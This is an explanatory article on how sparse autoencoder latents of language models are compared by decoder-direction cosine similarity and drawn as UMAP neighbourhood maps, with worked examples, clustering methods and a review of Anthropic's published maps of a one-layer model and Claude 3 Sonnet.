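# Neighbourhood maps of sparse autoencoder latents in decoder space

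## Sparse autoencoders, decoder directions and cosine similarity

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network trained on the activations of one layer to rewrite each list as a sum of a few learned directions. Each direction belongs to one unit of the autoencoder, called a latent or, in many papers, a feature. Many latents respond to something a person can name, such as a famous bridge, a bug in a program or flattery. Latents with similar directions often deal with related subjects, so researchers draw maps that put such latents side by side. They use the maps to browse what a model represents and to look for latents tied to deception, unsafe code and other dangers.

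### Why single neurons are hard to read

A single neuron, which supplies one number in a network's list of activations, can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, studied the 512 neurons of a very small one-layer language model. One of them fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so knowing that it is active tells us little about what the model is processing.

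One likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts in nearly perpendicular directions interfere with one another only slightly, which the network can tolerate as long as few of them are present at once.

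Superposition may not be the only reason neurons respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues also tried training models in which very few neurons fire at a time, and the neurons still responded to unrelated features. They explain this with a toy case in which one on-off neuron is used to predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different correct token. If the neuron fires for one situation only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favours the ambiguous neuron. This is part of why the group stopped trying to build models with readable neurons and instead decomposed the activations of a finished model.

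### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $\mathbf{x}$ for the activation vector of one layer at one token, with $d$ entries, and let the autoencoder have $F$ latents, usually many more than $d$. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder first computes how strongly each latent fires:

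$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent stays silent unless the activation vector points far enough along its encoder vector. A decoder then rebuilds the activation from the latents that fired:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$$

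Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} (x_k - \hat{x}_k)^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2 \, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises total activity, which drives most latents to zero on each token, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. In Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents, out of a million or more, were active on an average token. Other designs reach sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps only the $k$ largest activations.

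The penalty includes the length $\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$ because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every decoder vector to match. When the length is included, only the product of the two matters. Each latent's contribution to the reconstruction, $f_i\,\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i$, can therefore be written as $a_i \mathbf{u}_i$, where $\mathbf{u}_i = \mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i / \|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$ is the unit-length decoder direction and $a_i = f_i\,\|\mathbf{w}^{\text{dec}}_i\|_2$ is the activation. The reconstruction becomes $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i \mathbf{u}_i$. The latents in one autoencoder together form its dictionary. Their decoder directions all have length 1, so they are points on a sphere in the model's activation space. The maps depict this space, called decoder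 space.

Each latent thus has two vectors, and they can differ a good deal. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), on autoencoders for text embeddings, reports an average cosine of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors, an angle of about 55 degrees. The two vectors differed more for latents with a close neighbour. A plausible reason is that the encoder vector has to separate such a latent from its neighbour, so it emphasises whatever distinguishes the two, while the decoder vector only has to give the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction.

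A latent's decoder direction determines what it adds to the reconstruction when it fires, while the encoder and the ReLU or TopK step determine whether it fires. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an autoencoder can learn exactly the right decoder direction for a latent that TopK almost never selects. Such a latent would appear in the right place on a map but contribute almost nothing to reconstructions.

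Researchers test what a latent does by steering, which means changing the model's behaviour by setting a latent to a chosen value during a run. Templeton and colleagues split the activation $\mathbf{x}$ into the autoencoder's reconstruction and a leftover error, set one latent to a value $c$ inside the reconstruction, put the error back, and let the later layers run on the result. Everything except the one latent cancels, so the operation amounts to

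$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

Steering with a latent pushes the model's activations along the latent's decoder direction. If two latents have nearly the same decoder direction, equal pushes along them must have nearly the same effect, even if different text makes them fire. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp a latent outside the range it reached on ordinary text, and they mostly used values between −10 and 10 times its maximum. Clamping a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. At around a hundred times the maximum, models tended to produce nonsense, such as one token repeated forever.

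### Dead latents and feature splitting

A dead latent is one that stays at zero across a large sample of data. In the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, roughly 2%, 35% and 65% were dead over a sample of ten million tokens. A latent for a very rare subject can look dead if the sample is too small. Bricken and colleagues used 100 million examples and found 168 dead latents among 4,096, plus 292 that fired on fewer than one example in a million. A dead latent still has a decoder direction, so it appears on the map unless the mapmaker removes it.

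Dictionary size also changes what the live latents stand for. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of increasing size on the same small model. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 had three: one fired mainly on letters, another mainly on digits, and the third on strings that decode to readable text. The dictionary with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues used the term feature splitting for this replacement of one latent by several more specific ones in a larger dictionary. Among the three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest had one San Francisco latent, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven.

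Splitting is one reason to expect clusters on a map, since the more specific latents tend to have directions close to that of the broader one. So whether a subject appears as one point or many depends partly on how many latents the researcher chose.

### How a latent gets its label

Training does not label the latents. To interpret one, researchers usually start by running a large body of text through the model and collecting the passages on which the latent fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 passages, and a person can often guess the theme at a glance.

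When there are thousands of latents, a language model can interpret them instead of a person. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude examples of tokens on which a latent fires and asked for an explanation. To test the explanation, they had Claude predict from it alone the latent's activations on 60 unseen snippets of nine tokens each, then computed the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true values. Claude's predictions were clearly better for latents than for neurons. A blinded human rater, one of the paper's authors, also found latents more interpretable, on a much smaller sample. On a rubric where a score above 8 meant quite interpretable, the median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the rater could not form any hypothesis.

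A label based on a latent's strongest examples best describes its strong activations. Bricken and colleagues found that about 98% of the tokens that activated an Arabic script latent above 5 were in Arabic script, compared with 25% when it was barely active. The Golden Gate Bridge latent likewise fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. A label also describes what makes a latent fire, which may differ from its effect on the model's output. Only an intervention such as steering can check that effect. The captions on a map are therefore short guesses, good ones in many cases, about what makes each latent fire strongly.

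### What counts as a high cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For unit vectors such as decoder directions it is just the dot product:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}_i, \mathbf{u}_j) = \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d} u_{ik}\,u_{jk}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Calculating it requires only the autoencoder's weights. The main alternative is to compare the activations of two latents over a large sample of text, which takes far more computation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives this difference in computation as a reason for using decoder cosines, along with the fact that they capture a latent's effect on the reconstruction.

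People used to ordinary correlations will find most decoder cosines small. The right comparison is with chance, and chance looks odd in high dimensions. Take two random directions in $d$ dimensions and rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis. Their cosine is then simply the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages $1/d$. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. The exact distribution of the angle is also known: *Local angles and dimension estimation from data on manifolds* (2018) gives a formula under which the probability density at an angle $\theta$ is proportional to

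$$(\sin\theta)^{d-2}, \qquad 0 \le \theta \le \pi$$

When $d$ is large, this power of the sine is negligible except at angles very close to 90 degrees, so almost all pairs of random directions are nearly perpendicular.

Google's open model Gemma 2 2B has activation vectors with $d = 2{,}304$ entries at each layer, so the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2{,}304} = 1/48$, or about 0.02. A map concerns each latent's nearest neighbours, though, and the largest of many random cosines is higher than a typical one. The largest of 16,384 draws from a bell curve lies around 3.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the nearest of 16,384 random directions has a cosine near 0.08. This figure rises slowly with dictionary size, to about 0.10 for a million latents. *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* (2013) treats the smallest angle among many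 random points in detail.

A cosine of 0.3 is very large by comparison. It is more than 14 standard deviations from zero, and by the formula above, the probability that a random pair reaches it is below one in $10^{48}$. There are two caveats.

The simple chance level may be too low because it assumes directions spread evenly over all 2,304 dimensions. A trained decoder has to reconstruct real activations, which may vary mostly along far fewer. Suppose, for illustration, that all the decoder directions lay in a subspace of 200 dimensions. Cosines between random directions in that subspace would have a standard deviation of 0.07, the nearest of 16,384 would have a cosine of about 0.27, and a cosine of 0.3 would hardly stand out. Cosines above the simple chance level therefore show that decoder directions have some structure, but not that the structure has to do with meaning.

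Two directions can also have a cosine far above chance and still be far from identical. At a cosine of 0.3, the angle between them is about 73 degrees, and only 9% of one direction's squared length lies along the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* compares two dictionaries for the small model GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536, and finds 657 latents in the larger that lack a good match in the smaller. For one of these, the nearest latents in the smaller dictionary have cosines around 0.3. The paper still treats such latents as new, although the chance level for that model is only about 0.11. A cosine of 0.3 therefore suggests that two latents are related, but not that they represent the same thing. For pairs above 0.5, the same paper finds that decoder cosine closely tracks the similarity of the latents' activations, with a coefficient of determination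 of 0.87.

Real dictionaries fall between the two extremes. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) measured the cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour in several Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Gemma Scope is a public set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. The similarities were well above the random level, but few were extremely high.

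In some dictionaries, however, between 10 and 100 latents had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues inspected these pairs in one dictionary of about 262,000 latents and found that one latent in every pair was dead, meaning it did not fire on any of more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live latents fired on single digits or single letters. They guess that the autoencoder had begun to cover one continuous quantity with many closely packed latents, and that training then killed some of them. They had seen such packing in a toy experiment with points on a circle, where 24 evenly spaced latents would lie 15 degrees apart and so have a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with their nearest neighbours. Whatever the cause, the closest pairs on a map of that dictionary would each consist of one live latent and one dead one.

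### Why researchers want a map

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has about 12 million live latents. Spending one minute on each would take 200,000 hours, or roughly a hundred working years. Dictionaries need to be large to capture rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent only if its frequency in the training text is close to one over the number of live latents, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need roughly a billion live latents for an even chance.

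They found latents of interest mainly with targeted prompts, writing a sentence about a concept and checking which latents fired. This works well for concepts that somebody has thought to test. Researchers can also start from a known latent, list the latents whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own, and read their labels. The list may include latents that nobody would have thought to prompt for.

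A local map plots such a list in two dimensions. The researcher chooses one latent, finds the latents nearest to it in the full space, and plots only those, which makes groups among them visible. A whole-dictionary map plots every latent and suits broader questions, such as what main groups the dictionary contains and whether latents on one subject are close together. Anthropic has published both kinds. Both usually use UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep near neighbours near when it reduces the directions to two dimensions. Either kind can also combine several dictionaries, provided they come from the same layer of the same model, because their decoder directions are then in the same space. A combined map can show feature splitting, with a broad latent from a small dictionary surrounded by the more specific latents that replace it in a larger one.

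A whole-dictionary map has to fit thousands or millions of directions onto a flat page, so it cannot preserve all their distances. A local map has fewer points to place, but it shows a latent's nearest neighbours even when none of them are close. A latent whose best match has a cosine of 0.08, no better than chance for 16,384 directions in Gemma 2 2B, would still get a full page of neighbours. Readers need the cosines beside the map to tell such a page from a real cluster.

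## How a neighbourhood map is computed

A neighbourhood map is a scatter plot of latents computed from their decoder vectors. The mapmaker picks the latents, drops the dead ones, scales the decoder vectors to length 1 and finds each latent's nearest neighbours. UMAP then joins neighbours into a weighted graph and places the latents in two dimensions. Most mapmakers also group the points into clusters and label them.

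### Choosing and preparing the latents

Every map starts with a choice of model, layer and dictionary. For a local map, the mapmaker also chooses how many neighbours to plot. If they run UMAP on that subset alone, the size of the subset affects the neighbour graph. When a latent near the edge has its closest neighbours outside the subset, UMAP links it to the closest latents inside the subset instead.

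The rows of the table can also be vectors made from written descriptions of the latents. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had a language model write a short description of each of 36,864 latents for the small model SmolLM2. They turned the descriptions into vectors with a text-embedding model and mapped those. Points close together on such a map have similar descriptions, so a wrong description puts a latent in the wrong place. A map of decoder directions doesn't use the descriptions, so it can still show a wrongly described latent beside related ones.

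The mapmaker then drops the dead latents, which would otherwise add stray points to the map and take up places in the neighbour lists of live latents.

Scaling matters because decoder vectors can have different lengths. UMAP measures ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance unless the user asks for something else, and under that measure two vectors pointing the same way, one of length 1 and one of length 3, lie 2 apart. Once every vector has length 1, the squared Euclidean distance between two of them is $2 - 2\cos$, so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank neighbours identically. Choosing the cosine metric in UMAP has the same effect on the ranking without any scaling beforehand. UMAP's cosine distance is

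$$\delta_{ij} = 1 - \mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_j$$

which is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones.

For a dictionary of 16,384 latents, a laptop can compute all 134 million pairwise cosines and find each latent's nearest neighbours exactly. The 12 million live latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary form about 72 trillion pairs, so a map at that scale would normally need an approximate search. *UMAP* (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) favours a search that starts from rough guesses and improves them by checking the neighbours of neighbours. The search's running time grows roughly as $N^{1.14}$ in the number of points $N$, so doubling the dictionary multiplies the running time by about 2.2, compared with 4 for checking every pair.

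### From neighbours to a weighted graph

UMAP rescales the cosine distances separately around each point. It assumes the data are spread evenly over a curved surface, so where points look sparse, it treats the distances as stretched and shrinks them.

Let $i_1, \ldots, i_k$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of latent $i$. The ruler has two parts. The first is $\rho_i$, the distance from $i$ to its nearest neighbour:

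$$\rho_i = \min_{j} \{\delta_{i i_j} : \delta_{i i_j} > 0\}$$

The other is a scale $\sigma_i$, which UMAP finds by repeated bisection so that

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \exp\left(\frac{-\max(0,\ \delta_{i i_j} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right) = \log_2 k$$

Each term of this sum is the weight $v_{i \to j}$ of the link from $i$ to neighbour $j$. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, and the other weights decrease with distance beyond it. McInnes and colleagues chose $\log_2 k$ as the value of the sum by experiment.

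A link from $i$ to $j$ usually has a different weight from the link back, because each end uses its own ruler. UMAP merges the two:

$$v_{ij} = v_{i \to j} + v_{j \to i} - v_{i \to j}\, v_{j \to i}$$

If we read the two weights as the probabilities that two independent links exist, $v_{ij}$ is the probability that at least one of them exists. The combined link is therefore strong if either weight is high. Even a latent that is not among any other latent's neighbours has a link of weight 1 to its own nearest neighbour.

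Unlike the formula, the Python package counts each point as its own nearest neighbour, as the UMAP documentation explains. The default of 15 neighbours therefore means 14 others. McInnes's code, in *Source code for umap.umap_*, makes the weights of those 14 add up to $\log_2 15$, or about 3.9.

### Six invented latents

Take six unit vectors in four dimensions. The subjects are made up.

| Latent | Subject | Decoder direction |
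|---|---|---|
| A | bridges | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | ferries | (0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1) |
| C | San Francisco | (0.8, −0.4, 0.4, 0.2) |
| D | division by zero | (0.2, 0.8, −0.4, −0.4) |
| E | missing brackets | (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) |
| F | flattery | (0.1, −0.3, −0.3, 0.9) |

The cosine of A and B is 0.9, and that of B and C is $0.72 - 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.74$. A, B and C all have high cosines with one another. D and E also have a high cosine, 0.88. F's highest cosine is only 0.26, with C.

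Set $k = 3$ and follow the formulas above for latent A. Its neighbours are B, C and D, at cosine distances of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.80, so $\rho_A = 0.10$. The scale must satisfy

$$1 + e^{-0.10/\sigma_A} + e^{-0.70/\sigma_A} = \log_2 3 \approx 1.585$$

which gives $\sigma_A \approx 0.176$ and weights of 1 for B, 0.57 for C and 0.02 for D. Doing the same for every latent and merging the two directions produces this graph (a dash means that one latent is not among the other's three neighbours):

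| Pair | Cosine | Weight from the first | Weight from the second | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D–E | 0.88 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1 | 1 |
| B–C | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| C–F | 0.26 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| A–D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| A–F | 0.10 | – | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| B–E | 0.06 | – | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| A–E | 0.00 | – | 0.28 | 0.28 |
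| B–F | 0.00 | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The four pairs not in the table have no link.

The weights follow the cosines only loosely. C–F and B–D have the same cosine, 0.26, but C–F gets the full weight of 1 because C is F's nearest neighbour. UMAP will therefore pull flattery towards San Francisco as strongly as it pulls bridges towards ferries. A and E are linked even though they are exactly perpendicular, because E must be given three neighbours and only one latent is close to it.

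Now suppose that E is dead, meaning it never fires. If E stays in the map, D's strongest link is to E. If the mapmaker removes E, B becomes D's nearest neighbour and the weight of B–D rises from 0.36 to 1.

The choice of metric also affects the weights. With Euclidean distance on the same unit vectors, A has the same three neighbours in the same order, but its weight for C falls from 0.57 to 0.53 and its weight for D rises from 0.02 to 0.06.

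UMAP's disconnection_distance setting can cut long links. According to the documentation, without such a cut, a point that is maximally different from all others ends up with perfect similarity to a random set of them. For the cosine metric, the default cutoff is a distance of 2, so only exactly opposite directions lose their link. Lowering it to 0.7 in this example would keep the links among A, B and C and between D and E, but leave F with no links.

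### Laying the graph out in the plane

UMAP now needs positions $\mathbf{y}_i$ in the plane whose closeness matches the graph. It turns the distance $r$ between two drawn points into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + a\, r^{2b}}, \qquad r = \|\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{y}_j\|$$

UMAP chooses the constants $a$ and $b$ to fit this smooth curve to one that stays at 1 up to a distance called min_dist and then decays exponentially. McInnes and colleagues report $a \approx 1.929$ and $b \approx 0.79$ for the default settings of their 2018 software. With those values, the similarity is 0.95 at a distance of 0.1, 0.34 at a distance of 1 and 0.08 at a distance of 3.

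The layout should make $w_{ij}$ large where $v_{ij}$ is large and small where it is small. UMAP measures the mismatch by the cross-entropy between the two:

$$C = \sum_{i \ne j} \left[ v_{ij} \log \frac{v_{ij}}{w_{ij}} + (1 - v_{ij}) \log \frac{1 - v_{ij}}{1 - w_{ij}} \right]$$

The graph weights $v_{ij}$ are fixed by this stage, so only the terms containing $w_{ij}$ affect the layout. These are $-v_{ij}\log w_{ij}$ and $-(1 - v_{ij})\log(1 - w_{ij})$. The first term penalises drawing linked points far apart. For C and F, whose link has weight 1, it is about 2.5 at a distance of 3. The second term penalises drawing unlinked points close together. For C and E, which have no link, it is about 3.0 at a distance of 0.1.

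The loss from an unlinked pair shrinks fast with distance, to about 0.09 at a distance of 3 and 0.01 at a distance of 10. Once two unlinked groups have separated, changing the distance between them has little effect on the loss, so the sizes of the gaps between clusters on a map can be misleading.

Reducing the loss by small steps amounts to moving points under two forces. Differentiating the two logarithms gives the force that a link exerts on point $i$ and the force that pushes $i$ away from an unlinked point:

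$$\text{attraction: } -\frac{2ab\, r^{2(b-1)}}{1 + a r^{2b}}(\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{y}_j) \qquad \text{repulsion: } \frac{2b}{r^2 (1 + a r^{2b})}(\mathbf{y}_i - \mathbf{y}_j)$$

Computing the repulsion between every pair would be slow, so UMAP samples pairs. In each round it goes through the links and uses each with a probability equal to its weight. When it uses a link, it pulls the two points together and pushes one of them away from randomly drawn points, five by default. It treats those random points as unlinked without checking. The step size falls steadily to zero over the run, which by default lasts 500 rounds for small datasets and 200 for large ones. Over 500 rounds, UMAP uses the link A–B every time and B–D about 180 times.

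UMAP pushes each point away from randomly drawn points. These are almost never its neighbours among a million latents, but on a small map they often are, so UMAP pushes apart points that it is also pulling together. McInnes and colleagues warn that approximations like this random sampling can give poor layouts below about 500 points, and many local maps would be that small.

### What the settings control

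| Setting | Python default | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| n_neighbors | 15 | how many neighbours go into $\rho$, $\sigma$ and the graph |
| min_dist | 0.1 | how tightly points can pack on the page |
| metric | Euclidean | how UMAP measures distance in the full space |
| init | spectral | where the points start |
| random_state | none | the random draws in the neighbour search and the layout |

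A small value of n_neighbors preserves fine groups but tends to break the map into pieces, while a large one shows the overall shape but loses detail. Small values can also make accidental clumps look like real structure, as McInnes and colleagues found when they ran UMAP on uniformly random points from a cube. In 2018 they described detecting such layouts as a problem for further research.

The min_dist setting affects only the drawing stage. Changing it makes the clusters tighter or looser without changing the graph, so two maps of the same dictionary can look quite different even though they have the same links.

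Spectral initialisation places points using eigenvectors of a matrix built from the graph, so strongly linked points start near each other. Alternatives include random positions and projection onto the two directions of greatest variance in the data. The starting positions matter because the forces mostly adjust an arrangement locally and may never move a cluster across the map.

Fixing the random seed makes a layout repeatable within the same software, but no more accurate. According to a warning in the Python code, a future release will change the default initialisation and optimiser and will produce different layouts. The R version already differs, since uwot's *Dimensionality Reduction with UMAP* gives a default min_dist of 0.01, a tenth of the Python value. Readers cannot redraw a map from "default settings" alone, because they also need the package name and version.

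### Why some distortion is unavoidable

No choice of settings can make a flat map preserve the distances between latents in every case. For example, if four latents have decoder directions that are all perpendicular to one another, every pair has a cosine of 0, so a faithful map would put every pair at the same distance, say 1. Once the first two points are placed 1 apart, only two places in the plane are at distance 1 from both, and these are $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ apart. The third and fourth points must each go in one of these two places, so they end up either 0 or 1.73 apart, not 1.

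In any two-dimensional drawing of four distinct points, the longest distance between points is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times the shortest. This is because some three of the points always form an angle of at least 90 degrees. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, its angles add up to 360 degrees, so one of them is at least 90. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the three angles around it add up to 360 degrees, so one is at least 120. If three points lie on a line, the angle at the middle one is 180. In a triangle with an angle of 90 degrees or more, the squared length of the side opposite that angle is at least the sum of the squares of the other two sides, so that side is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times as long as the shorter of the other two. A square achieves the minimum ratio, with diagonals about 41% longer than its sides.

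UMAP gives all six pairs of these latents a weight of 1, because the distance between the latents in each pair is exactly the nearest-neighbour distance. Which pairs end up further apart on the map then depends on the starting positions and the random draws, and does not reflect any difference between the latents. This problem is common because most pairs of decoder directions are close to perpendicular.

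A flat map can also fail to preserve nearest neighbours. If latent P is the nearest neighbour of both Q and R on the map, then QR is the longest side of the triangle PQR, or ties for longest, so the angle at P is at least 60 degrees. At most six such angles fit around P, so at most six points in the plane can have the same nearest neighbour. The limit is much higher in the full space. If one broad San Francisco latent from a small dictionary were the nearest neighbour of all eleven San Francisco latents in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, at least five of the eleven would have to appear closer to some other point on a combined map.

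### Finding and labelling clusters

Readers can pick out clusters by eye, but on a map with thousands of points most mapmakers use an algorithm. The usual choice is HDBSCAN, which groups points by density and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance. For each point $i$ it first computes a core distance $c_i$, the distance to the $m$-th nearest neighbour, which is large where points are sparse. It then replaces the distance between two points by

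$$\delta^{\text{reach}}_{ij} = \max(c_i,\ c_j,\ \delta_{ij})$$

so that two points count as close only if each also has other points nearby. HDBSCAN joins all points whose new distance lies under a cut-off and then lowers the cut-off step by step. As it falls, large groups shed points and split. Groups below a minimum size do not count as clusters. Among the rest, the algorithm keeps those whose members stay together over the widest range of cut-offs, measured on a scale of 1 divided by distance. Points that belong to none of them get the label "noise".

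The six invented latents show why noise can be so common. With $m = 2$, the core distances are 0.20 for A, 0.26 for B and C, 0.74 for D, 0.94 for E and 0.90 for F. At any cut-off between 0.26 and 0.74, A, B and C form one group, while D, E and F stand alone. D and E have a cosine of 0.88, but they do not form a dense region because each would need two close neighbours.

The most direct way to cluster latents is to run HDBSCAN on the decoder directions and use UMAP only to draw the map. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder*, an informal post by a group called Team Steer, did this for dictionaries trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, using cosine distance and a minimum cluster size of 3. HDBSCAN labelled more than 90% of the latents as noise at every layer of Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 Small, it placed about 35% of the latents in clusters at the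 best layer. Latents labelled as noise have no dense group around them, but many could still have a clear meaning.

Clustering is harder in high dimensions partly because points tend to lie at similar distances from one another, so dense regions stand out less and take far more points to detect. A tutorial in the UMAP documentation shows this with 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It first reduces the images to 50 dimensions by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance. HDBSCAN then assigns only 17% of the images to clusters, though almost all of those correctly. When UMAP instead reduces the original images to two dimensions, with n_neighbors at 30 and min_dist at 0, HDBSCAN assigns more than 99% of them, and the clusters match the true digits well (the adjusted Rand index is 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match).

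The tutorial's clusters can be checked against the ten known digit classes. Latents have no known classes, and clusters found after UMAP may partly be artefacts of it. The tutorial warns that UMAP does not fully preserve density and can tear one cluster into several. As a compromise, some authors therefore reduce the directions to an intermediate number of dimensions, cluster there, and make a separate two-dimensional layout for the page. The documentation suggests 10 or 50 dimensions for clustering. Up to eleven points can be equidistant in ten dimensions, compared with three in the plane, so UMAP has to distort distances less, and the space is still small enough for HDBSCAN to find dense regions.

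An intermediate reduction can also be used only to draw the map. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) reduced the decoder vectors of a sparse autoencoder for the image model InceptionV1 to four dimensions with UMAP, then to two with a second UMAP run. She thought this best preserved the high-dimensional structure, but the paper does not measure how well it does so.

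After clustering, the mapmaker can label each cluster with the same tools used for single latents. Team Steer collected the latents' strongest activations and asked a language model, GPT-4o mini, to explain both single latents and whole clusters. One cluster in GPT-2 Small contains 17 latents for compass directions, including four for north and five for west. Another has 11 latents, some with individual labels about baking and others with vague labels such as punctuation, numerical values or spatial relationships. The cluster's own label is about cooking.

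The cooking label may be right for the vague latents, in which case the grouping has revealed what they are for. But recipes may also have dominated the pooled examples, so that the language model described only the majority. A reader cannot tell which from the label alone, so a cluster label should be checked against a latent's own activations before anyone relies on it for that latent.

### The ranked list of neighbours

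A researcher can find the latents nearest to a given one without drawing the map, by multiplying its decoder direction by the matrix of all the others and sorting the resulting cosines. For 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B this takes about 38 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. The result does not depend on n_neighbors, min_dist, starting positions or a seed.

For the flattery latent in the example, the list is C 0.26, A 0.10, B 0.00, E −0.06, D −0.46. None of these latents is close to it, but the finished map would not show this because flattery has a full-strength link to San Francisco there.

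Marcílio-Jr and Eler point out that a similarity search is local and starts from a known latent, so it gives little help in finding families of concepts that nobody has thought to look for, or in spotting rare and isolated latents. A map can suggest candidates for both, which cosine similarities can then confirm or rule out.

A list also leaves out how the neighbours relate to each other. If latents B and C both have a high cosine with A, they could be near-duplicates of each other or represent two different aspects of the same subject, and their cosines with A do not distinguish these cases. A table of the cosines between all pairs of the twenty nearest latents would show which is true. It has 190 distinct entries, needs no projection and fits on one page.

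## Anthropic's maps of a one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic researchers published maps of latents from a one-layer transformer built for research and from Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The evidence in both cases is observational, since the researchers read the labels on each map and described the groups they saw.

### The 2023 map of two dictionaries in one plane

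The one-layer model has 512 neurons in the layer under study, so each decoder direction is a list of 512 numbers. Bricken and colleagues placed all 4,096 latents of one dictionary and all 512 of a smaller one in a single plane, 4,608 points in total. A second map adds a dictionary of 16,384 latents and has 20,992 points. An appendix lists the settings:

| UMAP run | Latents | Output dimensions | min_dist |
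|---|---|---|---|
| First map | 512 + 4,096 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Clusters for the first map | 512 + 4,096 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Second map | 512 + 4,096 + 16,384 | 2 | 0.01 |

Every run uses cosine distance and an n_neighbors value of 15.

Bricken and colleagues found the clusters on the first map by applying HDBSCAN, with a minimum cluster size of three, to a ten-dimensional UMAP embedding. Because they did not use the two-dimensional map for clustering, a cluster that is connected in ten dimensions can appear in separate pieces on the map. UMAP may also have created some of the clusters. When Team Steer ran HDBSCAN directly on the decoder directions of larger models, it classified most latents as noise. The appendix gives no random seed or software version, so other researchers can repeat the method but will probably get a somewhat different map.

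Bricken and colleagues point out clusters for base64 strings and Arabic script on the second map, along with many tight clusters for other specific contexts. Some of the tightness comes from the map's min_dist setting, which is a tenth of UMAP's default.

The base64 cluster is the best documented. The smaller dictionary's single base64 latent splits into three in the larger one, and together the three fire on roughly the same text as the original. The letter latent and the digit latent predict nearly the same next tokens. The main difference is that the digit latent gives digits a much lower score, because the tokenizer would already have merged two adjacent digits into one token.

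Bricken and colleagues had noticed the base64 and Arabic families by reading latents before they drew this map. The latents in either family could have been scattered across the map, but they appeared close together. This is better evidence than a cluster that somebody names only after seeing it, though it covers just two families.

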